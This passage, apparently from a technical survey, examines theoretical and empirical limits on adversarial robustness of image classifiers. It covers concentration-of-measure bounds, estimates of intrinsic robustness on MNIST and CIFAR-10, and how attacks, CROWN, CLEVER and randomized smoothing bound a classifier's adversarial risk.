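The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, although distances between points grow with it. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points are typically about 78 apart. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs, an adversary with a budget of 3 can still reach an error from at least three quarters of all inputs. Other shapes grow faster than half-spaces when widened. In high dimensions, widening a central ball by 1 raises its probability from 0.01 to about 0.18, about twice the value for a half-space that also starts at 0.01.

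### How the premise differs from the transport bound

The transport bound requires no assumptions about the classifier and depends on how the two classes are arranged. The bound from the concentration function doesn't depend on the labels, but it requires the classifier to have some ordinary error. At α = 0 the error region can be empty, so h is 0 and the lower bound on adversarial error is also 0.

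Concentration results also usually bound error-region risk, which uses the correct label at the altered input, and not the corrupted-instance risk R_ε. The two definitions agree on any input whose whole ε-ball has one correct label. A classifier with an ordinary risk of at least α therefore satisfies

R_ε(f) ≥ h(α, ε) − P(some point within ε of X has a different correct label from X).

If no permitted change alters the correct label, which is a common assumption for small changes to photographs, the subtracted term is zero.

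*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task on which the two approaches give very different results. The two classes are uniform on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They are 0.3 apart, so at budgets below 0.15 the transport bound is zero, and a classifier that checks whether the radius exceeds 1.15 makes no errors.

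A classifier with some ordinary error is much more vulnerable to an adversary. Among regions of equal area on a sphere, caps grow least when expanded by a fixed distance, so the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy there and n the dimension. With 500 dimensions and 99 per cent accuracy, this bound is about 0.104. An adversary that can move a point by up to 0.15 can reach an error from about 85 per cent of the inner sphere.

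Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but an attack that searched only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula allows a distance of about 0.23. A simpler network with quadratic units, trained in the same way, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the simpler network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but it had adversarial examples. Making no errors on a test set therefore does not establish that α is zero.

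### Other spaces and other definitions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space. Suppose that widening any region with probability at least ½ to include all points within distance b covers all but a small probability s of the space. Then widening any error region E with probability above s by b covers at least half the space. Otherwise, the points outside the widened region would have probability above ½, and widening that set by b would cover all but s of the space. It would then have to include part of E, which is impossible because every point of E is further than b from the set. Widening E by b a second time therefore covers all but s of the space.

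One example is any distribution with n independent coordinates, where the budget is the number of coordinates the adversary may change. A budget proportional to √n is enough to reach an error from most inputs. McDiarmid's inequality gives explicit constants. With 10,000 coordinates and an ordinary error of 1 per cent, the adversary can reach an error from 99 per cent of inputs by changing about 300 coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this result doesn't apply to photographs.

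*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generative model produces the images from normally distributed random numbers. If moving these numbers by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr, the formula for the normal distribution gives a lower bound on h when ε is replaced by ε/L.

Fawzi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's prediction as a success for the adversary, whether or not the new label is correct, so their bound applies even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. If a classifier predicts each of two labels for half of the images and ε/L is 2, the adversary can change the prediction on at least 95 per cent of the images. Each of these images also counts as a failure in R_ε. The bound does not apply to a classifier that always predicts the same label, but such a classifier is wrong on every image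 with a different correct label.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to estimate h from data. Searching over all regions would not work. Suppose the sampled images lie more than ε apart, and a region consists only of the isolated points at a fraction α of them. Widening this region by ε adds no other image, so the sample value of h is α, the lowest possible. But under a continuous distribution the isolated points have probability zero, so the region gives no information about the population.

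The search must therefore be limited to a simpler family of regions. A complexity penalty φ(m, δ) bounds the probability that, for at least one region in the family, the share of m sampled points differs from the true probability by δ or more. A finite VC dimension provides such a penalty. The widened regions need their own penalty φ_ε, because widening can turn a simple family into a complicated one. If h_G is the concentration function restricted to the family G, then with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε) its sample value lies between

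h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ and h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ.

For ℓ∞ budgets, Mahloujifar and colleagues used regions consisting of everything outside T boxes. Widening such a region shrinks the boxes, so the widened region has the same form. For ℓ2 budgets, they used unions of T balls. They proved that the sample value converges to the true h(α, ε) with probability 1 as T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ points and h is continuous in α at the chosen level.

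The theorem gives no rate and assumes that the search finds the best region in the family. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to 75 boxes. Even 40 boxes would require 2.56 million images under the T⁴ rule, but the dataset has 60,000. The penalty in the proof would require several hundred billion images to guarantee an accuracy of 0.05.

Their search for ℓ∞ regions is a heuristic based on the idea that errors do least harm in sparse parts of the space:

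1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keep the densest share q.
2. Group these images into T clusters and enclose each cluster in a box.
3. Widen each box by ε and let the error region be everything outside the widened boxes. The adversary then cannot reach an error from inside an original box.
4. Adjust q until the error region still contains a share α of the images and its widened version contains as few as possible.

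Restricting the family did not remove overfitting completely. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the widened region contained 13.7 per cent of the training images but 18.1 per cent of the test images.

### What a restricted search proves

A restricted search can miss better regions, so the widened region it finds has a probability of at least h. The result is therefore an upper bound on the lowest possible adversarial error, apart from sampling error, and not a lower bound that every classifier must obey. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that the search bounds concentration from above, but they also call the result an "estimated lower bound" on the adversarial risk of existing classifiers, which is acceptable only because of the word "estimated".

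The search proves that robust error regions exist. Once the region is fixed, held-out images give unbiased estimates of its probability before and after widening. A classifier with these probabilities as its standard and adversarial error rates exists in principle, although it may be impossible to learn. The published test figures are slightly too low because the researchers chose T based on its results on the test images.

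They compared their regions with the error rates that other researchers had reported for robustly trained models. Each cell gives the ordinary error followed by the adversarial error, in per cent:

| Dataset and budget | Trained model | Region found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20 / 10.70 | 1.35 / 8.28 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00 / 20.00 | 1.08 / 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70 / 52.96 | 14.22 / 29.21 |

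They concluded from the first row that the MNIST model was close to the intrinsic limit, and from the last that concentration could not explain all of the adversarial error on CIFAR-10. The conclusion about CIFAR-10 is much safer, because errors in the measurements make the gap between the model's error and the limit look smaller than it is. An attack can miss successful perturbations, which makes the model's error look too low, and the search can miss better regions, which makes the limit look too high. A large gap is therefore good evidence that concentration is not the only cause, but a small one may just be the result of a poor search.

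### Half-spaces

The small gap on MNIST turned out to be misleading. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A widened half-space is still a half-space, and a simple formula gives its distance from any point. The number of examples needed for accuracy δ is proportional to n log n/δ², without the extra factor for T boxes.

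They also extended the normal formula. For a normal distribution with covariance Σ and any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞,

h(α, ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p),

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector, measured in the ℓp norm. This is a true lower bound on adversarial error, in the error-region sense, because it covers all regions. It holds only for normal data.

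If Σ is the identity, a half-space that limits a single coordinate attains the bound, so both searches can be tested against a known optimum. On 30,000 samples with 784 coordinates, α = 0.05 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true value is 25.95 per cent. The half-space search found 26.37 per cent. The box search found 89.75 per cent, which is far from the optimum even though the distribution is simple.

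For images, Prescott and colleagues looked for directions along which the data vary widely compared with how far the adversary can move them. They took these directions from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and set the boundary so that the half-space contained a share α of the images. The table shows the share of test images in the widened region:

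| Dataset | α | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

The region at 6.28 per cent shows that 18.13 per cent is not a lower bound for every classifier with 5 per cent ordinary error. The new values are also close to α, which h can't go below, so they can't be lowered much further. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the adversarial error of existing models on these datasets. The evidence supports this conclusion for the budgets they tested, provided that small changes preserve the correct label.

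### Restricting errors to ambiguous images

A half-space can be a very implausible error region. For example, E could consist of the darkest 5 per cent of images. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower the mean brightness of an image by at most 8/255, so it can reach E only from images that are already nearly dark enough. But no sensible training method produces a classifier that mislabels all of these dark images and labels every other image correctly.

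*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) makes this objection with two normal classes. In the running example, with means −1 and 1, suppose the correct label is the sign of the input. For α = 0.05, the region that grows least is one of the outer tails, such as everything below −2.285, where inputs are easiest to classify. Widening it by 0.5 raises its probability to 0.109. A classifier with its threshold at 0.21 instead of 0 also errs on 5 per cent of inputs, but these lie next to the class boundary, and widening that region by 0.5 raises its probability to 0.291.

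To exclude implausible regions, they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of labels from many human annotators for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If η_y is the share of annotators who chose label y and c is the official label, the label uncertainty of an image is

1 − η_c + max over y ≠ c of η_y.

An image labelled "cat" has an uncertainty of 0 if all annotators choose "cat", and 0.6 if 70 per cent choose "cat" and 30 per cent "dog". The maximum of 2 means all annotators agree on a different label.

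The average over all test images was below 0.1. For images misclassified by the leading models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, the average lay between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and about 8 per cent ordinary error, they obtained these figures:

| | Accuracy under attack |
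|---|---|
| Estimated limit, no label constraint | 90% |
| Estimated limit, uncertainty at least 0.17 | 82% |
| Best trained model at the time | 66% |

The constraint can only lower the true limit, so ambiguous images may account for part of the models' adversarial error. Zhang and Evans call the figure of 82 per cent a legitimate upper bound on robustness, but it comes from a greedy search over unions of cubes. As with the earlier estimates, a better search could find a region that raises it. The limit also applies only to classifiers whose errors are at least as ambiguous as those of the models in the ranking, so it would not cover a future classifier with clearer mistakes.

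### Higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumptions of an earlier bound by Shafahi and colleagues. That bound covers classifiers with no ordinary error. Let the inputs of one class lie in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ with a density of at most U, and let a classifier assign this class to less than half of the cube's volume. Then a random input of the class is misclassified or has a different prediction within an ℓ2 distance of ε with probability at least

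1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For a uniform class, U is 1 and the bound is 0.993 at ε = 1, in any number of dimensions. The bound becomes useless if the class occupies a tiny part of the cube, because its density must then be very high somewhere.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes occupy by enclosing each class in three image datasets in a box and writing the box's volume as e^(−λn). In a dataset of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 for images of 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 for 96 × 96. Even with λ = 0.80, the bound is positive only if the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about 0.25, a typical change of half the full range. Successful attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

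The volumes are rough estimates. To get enough images, the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each seed photograph, and these copies may not represent the whole class. At 96 × 96 pixels, the images barely outnumbered the dimensions, which tends to make the box too small and may explain part of the rise in λ. A small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

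They then attacked 192 networks and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution increased. They measured difficulty by the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. For an undefended classifier on the seed images, built on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, this change fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400. The corresponding ℓ2 distance rose from 0.15 to 0.29 because the larger image has 39 times as many colour values, so the attack became harder under a fixed ℓ2 budget even though it became easier per pixel.

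Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) addresses one architecture, convolutional networks with random weights. Its results give no lower bound for classifiers in general.

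## Measuring the robustness of one trained classifier

The 66 per cent accuracy under attack that Zhang and Evans compare with their estimated limit is for a single trained model, and it depends on how it was measured. For a fixed classifier f, attacks and certificates bound the adversarial risk R_ε(f) from opposite sides. An attack searches for permitted changes that cause an error. Every error it finds is real, but it may miss others, so the share of inputs that f gets wrong under attack is a lower bound on the risk. A certificate proves that no permitted change alters the decision on a given input. Some safe inputs may lack a certificate, so the share of inputs without a certificate for the correct label is an upper bound on the risk.

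Many papers report distances instead of error rates. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently. A correctly labelled input fails at budget ε if r(x) is at most ε. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.7 shows that r(x) is at most 0.7, and a certificate of radius 0.3 shows that r(x) is more than 0.3. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on distance but a lower bound on error.

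Suppose f mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs without any attack, an attack succeeds on another 3,500, and certificates cover 4,000 of the correctly labelled inputs. The remaining 1,500 may or may not be safe, so the adversarial risk on this sample lies between 0.45 and 0.60. Only a better attack or a better certificate can narrow this range.

### Sampling error for a fixed classifier

By Hoeffding's inequality, the adversarial risk on a sample of 10,000 fresh test inputs is within 0.014 of R_ε(f) with probability at least 95 per cent. This bound needs no complexity term as long as f was fixed before the inputs were drawn. In the example, R_ε(f) lies between 0.436 and 0.614 with at least 95 per cent confidence.

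An analyst can run any number of attacks on the same inputs without widening this margin, because together they can't find more errors than exist on the sample, and the margin already covers all of those. The same holds for combining several kinds of deterministic certificate.

Small samples are common because some of the measures below are slow. With 100 inputs, the margin is 0.136.

### Attacks as an evaluation procedure

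A typical attack uses the gradient, which describes how the classifier's output changes with the input. It alters the input in steps that make the correct label less likely, keeping the total change to the input within the budget. Anyone can check a reported error by running the classifier on the altered input and measuring the altered input's distance from the original.

The choice of attack can matter more than the differences between classifiers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran two attacks on the same networks until both succeeded on every image. One was the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, and the other was the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which repeats steps of fixed size. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the average changes were:

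| Norm | CW | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.500 | 4.439 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.455 | 0.288 |

Using only I-FGSM would overstate the average ℓ2 distance about threefold, and using only CW would overstate the average ℓ∞ distance by more than half. The true averages are at most 1.500 for ℓ2 and 0.288 for ℓ∞. Averaging the smaller of the two attacks' distances for each image would give upper bounds at least as tight.

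Attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. The network then appears robust until somebody builds an attack that does not depend on those gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes building such attacks as slow and often far from obvious, and argues for measuring the degree of masking.

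Error rates under attack don't prove that one classifier is more robust than another. If attacks find an error of 0.53 for one classifier and 0.34 for another, the second may be more robust, or it may only have resisted the attacks that people tried. Proving that the second is more robust would require a certified error below 0.53 for it.

### Dividing the margin by a gradient bound

Pydi and Jog cited three classifier-specific measures: a gradient-based guarantee, the CROWN certificate and the CLEVER score. All three use the margin. A network gives each class j a score f_j(x) and picks the class c with the highest score. The margin over class j is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the decision can change to j only where g falls to zero.

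Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bounded how fast that can happen. Take a ball of radius ρ around x, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g anywhere in the ball. A change of size s ≤ ρ lowers the margin by at most Ls, so class j cannot overtake c within a distance of

min(g(x)/L, ρ).

The smallest of these values over all classes j is a certified radius, and the analyst can choose ρ to maximize it. The gradient must be measured in the dual norm, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget.

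For example, suppose there are two classes, the margin is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and it equals 2 at the input. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Its ℓ2 norm is 5, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 2/5 = 0.4. Its ℓ1 norm is 7, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 2/7, or about 0.286. Both radii are exact, as they are for every linear classifier.

When the margin is curved, the guaranteed distance can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Let g(x) = 1 − x² on the line, with the input at 0. The decision changes at distance 1. Within a ball of radius ρ the steepest slope is 2ρ, so the guarantee is min(1/(2ρ), ρ). It equals 0.5 at both ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.707 at ρ = 0.707. The slope is unbounded over the whole line, so a global slope bound would give no guarantee.

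The difficult step is finding L, or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko did this under the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian kernel methods, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to the training points, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They bounded each term of a sum by its own worst case, although no single input may produce all of these worst cases at once, and they concede that the result for kernel methods is "not very tight". Their local bounds on the gradient were still up to eight times smaller than global ones. The method extends to deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers.

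This guarantee depends only on the trained parameters and, for kernel methods, the training points. It requires no random sampling around the input.

### Linear bounds through the layers

Most networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs max(0, y). Finding r(x) exactly for such networks is NP-complete. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that an exact solver can take several hours for one input to a network with only 300 neurons. Their method, CROWN, replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above its output and one below.

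Suppose that y stays between l and u for all permitted changes. If l is at least 0, the output is y, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the upper line joins the two end points,

u(y − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line is ay for some a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 if it is smaller, which minimises the area between the lower line and the true output. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is ¾(y + 1) and the lower line is y. At y = 0, where the neuron's output is 0, the two lines allow anything from 0 to 0.75.

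To certify an input, CROWN works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each neuron's output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can repeat the substitution down to the input. The margin is then at least wᵀx + b throughout the ball. The minimum of this bound over the ball is its value at the original input minus ε times the dual norm of w. If that minimum is positive, no perturbation in the ball can change the decision. Since l and u depend on the budget, CROWN repeats the whole calculation at each step of a binary search for the largest budget it can certify.

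A network with one input and two neurons shows how a certificate can fall short. Let the margin be

g(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1)

and let the input be 1. The decision changes at x = −1.5, so r(1) = 2.5. With a budget of 2, x ranges from −1 to 3. The second neuron's sum is never positive, so its output is 0. The first neuron has the lower line x, which gives g(x) ≥ 0.5 + x ≥ −0.5, and this certifies nothing. CROWN's largest certified radius is 1.5. If the analyst sets a = 0 for the first neuron, the bound at a budget of 2 becomes 0.5, and the certified radius rises to the exact value of 2.5. The rule that minimises the area is a sensible default, but it doesn't always give the best certificate.

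In the CROWN experiments, Zhang and colleagues certified 100 test images per network, each against one randomly chosen wrong class. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.00169. This was 26 per cent larger than an earlier method's, but with pixel values scaled to a range of 1 it is about 0.43/255, far below the common budget of 8/255. The average doesn't show how much of this gap is due to the network and how much to CROWN's linear bounds. It also doesn't give an upper bound on the error rate R_ε(f), which would require the share of images with a certified radius of at least ε against every wrong class.

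CROWN doesn't need random samples around an input either, but it is slow. Each of these images took about 17 seconds on one processor thread, so 10,000 images would take about 46 hours, even if each were checked against only one wrong class.

### CLEVER's estimate of the steepest gradient

Neither of these certificates was practical in 2018 for large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Weng and colleagues therefore kept the formula min(g(x)/L, ρ) but estimated L from random samples. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), takes four steps for each image and wrong class:

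1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm of the margin at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest values and use its upper end point as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the study of how the largest values in random samples behave. As samples grow, the distribution of their rescaled maximum can converge to only three families, if it converges at all, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. Weng and colleagues found that, on every network, a standard test did not reject the reverse Weibull fit for at least 93 per cent of images. But the fit describes only the gradients at the sampled points. If the margin is steep only in one billionth of the ball,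 there is a 99.95 per cent chance that all 512,000 samples miss that part.

The theory also doesn't quite apply to ReLU networks. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. If the batches were large enough, each would contain the highest value, so the maxima would all be equal and a distribution couldn't be fitted to them.

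Uniform sampling in high dimensions also rarely reaches points close to the image. Half of the volume of an ℓ2 ball in 3,072 dimensions lies in the outermost 0.023 per cent of its radius, so nearly every sample from a ball of radius 5 is almost exactly 5 away from the image. For their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the CW attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. The score for such a network therefore depends on gradients measured far from where the decision changes.

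A valid lower bound on r(x) can never exceed a distance at which an attack has succeeded. Weng and colleagues compared the score with the CW distance under the ℓ2 norm. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score was larger for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the wrong class. On two other ImageNet networks, it was larger for at most 4 per cent. They tested 100 images, so the 25 per cent figure is consistent with a population rate of about 11 to 39 per cent. For a small CIFAR-10 network with a smooth activation function, the average score against the second most likely class was 0.599, above the average distance of 0.262 at which CW reached that class. When any wrong class counted, the average score was 0.219, below the average distance of 0.253.

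One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on one graphics card, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes for each image and wrong class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 to 100 batches usually gave similar scores, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is close to L.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample. It is any vulnerable network with an added first step that rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The rounding changes almost nothing for images with 8-bit colour, but it makes the network a step function of its input, flat everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER's random samples almost surely land on the flat parts, where the gradient is 0, so the vulnerable network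 gets the highest possible score.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps take up one hundred-millionth of each step, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that 512,000 samples of a single input value all miss them. Only the estimate of L would then be wrong. The formula of Hein and Andriushchenko would still be correct, but the true L is so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

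Goodfellow added that numerical rounding can have the same effect by accident, for instance when a neuron saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (October 2018) that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply the rounding as usual but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two input transformations that mask gradients, and the masking no longer raised the score. Against the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colour values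 reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

This reply answers the objection only for masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows the cause could remove it, and his objection still holds for masking that goes undetected. The score is also still an estimate, and the later CROWN paper, whose five authors had all worked on CLEVER, states that it "is not a certified lower bound". A high CLEVER score is therefore not enough to call a classifier robust, though a low one is a reason to look for stronger attacks.

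The reply also introduced a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the gradient norm b at the input itself and the largest curvature a in the ball, which gives a radius of

(−b + √(b² + 2a g(x)))/a.

In the example with g(x) = 1 − x², b is 0 and a is 2, so the radius is exactly 1, compared with 0.707 from the first-order formula. On a real network, the curvature has to be estimated from samples too. Neither the first-order nor the second-order score was consistently higher. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher for 82 per cent of images when the target was the second most likely class, but for only 24 per cent when the target was a random class.

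### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the outputs of the network f, not its internals. It builds a new classifier f_σ, which returns the label f is most likely to give when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 robustness guarantee for f_σ in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

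Suppose f gives the noised input label c with probability p above ½. If the adversary moves the input by a distance s, the cloud of noised inputs moves by s as well, and part of it may leave the region where f answers c. Among all regions that hold probability p, a half-space facing directly away from the movement loses the most. Even then, the probability of label c is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above ½ as long as

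s < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. If the analyst also knows that no other label has a probability above q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

The certificate applies to f_σ, not to f. Suppose f is wrong only on a fine grid of isolated points, and the adversary can move any input onto one of them. The adversary can then make f fail on every input, but random noise hits the grid with probability zero, so f_σ may be perfectly robust. To benefit from the certificate, a user has to deploy f_σ, which means running f on many noised copies of each input.

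Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the analyst draws noised copies and uses a lower confidence limit. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) accordingly describes the guarantee as probabilistic. The number of copies limits the radius even if they all receive the same label. With a failure probability of 0.001 per input and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radii are:

| Noised copies per input | Lower limit for p | Largest certified radius |
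|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

More noise increases these limits in proportion to σ, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. For 10,000 test inputs with 100,000 copies each, the network has to run a billion times. On average, at most ten of the certificates would be false, which adds at most 0.001 to the expected error of the certified rate.

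A certificate shows that a classifier's decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* uses smoothing to certify that altered inputs keep their wrong label throughout a ball around them, and measures the strength of an attack by the ball's radius. An analyst computing a certified error rate must therefore count mislabelled inputs as failures, even if they have a certificate.

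### Distance is not accuracy

A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, so r(x) is infinite for every input. The gradient of its margin is 0, CROWN can certify any budget, CLEVER returns its cap of 5, and smoothing gives p = 1. The classifier is still wrong half the time if the two classes are equally common.

Less extreme classifiers show the same problem. In the running example, with normal classes centred at −1 and 1, moving the threshold away from the data increases the average distance to the boundary while making the classifier worse:

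| Classifier | Average distance | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 1.17 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Threshold at 3 | 3.01 | 0.489 | 0.497 |
| Always answers 1 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The CLEVER and CROWN experiments leave out misclassified images, so a high ordinary error is even easier to overlook. Hein and Andriushchenko recommend reporting robustness guarantees alongside the usual measures of performance, though the adversarial risk already combines robustness and performance.

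### Published error rates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The trained CIFAR-10 models used as comparisons in the concentration studies had an error under attack of 53 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent in 2021, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Because the error fell so much in two years, neither figure should be taken as the current record.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that a smoothed ImageNet classifier was certifiably correct on 49 per cent of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a certified error of 51 per cent. No other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet at the time. The 51 per cent figure can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures, because the dataset and norm are different and it is an upper bound on the error.

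The choice of norm matters especially at ImageNet resolution. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only ℓ2 balls, although other noise distributions can certify other shapes. Changing each of an ImageNet input's 150,528 colour values by 0.33/255, less than one step of 8-bit colour, moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

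## Bounding a whole class of classifiers with Rademacher and sample complexity

A test on fresh inputs shows how robust a trained classifier is, but its error under attack can be far lower on the training images than on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on about 96 per cent of its training images but only 47 per cent of test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training methods reached about 80 per cent on training images and 60 per cent on test images. Learning theory has upper bounds on the gap between training and test error that hold for every classifier in a class F at once, and lower bounds on the number of examples that any learner needs.

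### What the complexity bound limits

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and let ℓ_ε(f, x, y) be the largest loss that f incurs anywhere within ε of x. The adversarial Rademacher complexity of F is

Rad_ε(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_ε(f, x_i, y_i) ],

where the σ_i are random signs, as in the ordinary definition. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

population adversarial risk ≤ sample adversarial risk + 2 Rad_ε(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

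This is the ordinary theorem applied to the worst-case loss, so it needs no new proof. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If the complexity is 0.05 and a trained classifier has a sample risk of 0.04, its population risk is at most 0.158.

The theorem bounds the gap between a classifier's error on the sample and its true error, but it gives no lower bound on the error that holds for every classifier, or even for every classifier in F. A class that contains only one constant classifier has complexity 0, although its risk is ½ when the labels are equally likely. A very rich class may contain a perfectly robust classifier and still have a complexity near its maximum. Yin and colleagues point out that the largest gap in the class is of the same order as the complexity, so a high complexity means that some classifier in F has a much lower error on the sample than its true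 error, though the learner may not have picked that classifier.

### Linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack

Let F contain the rules that answer with the sign of wᵀx, where the ℓp norm of w is at most W. An ℓ∞ adversary does most damage by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin y wᵀx to

y wᵀx − ε‖w‖₁.

If the loss is a decreasing function of the margin with slope at most L, its complexity is at most L times the complexity of the margins. We can therefore work with the margins. Writing S for the sum of the random signs, their complexity is the average of

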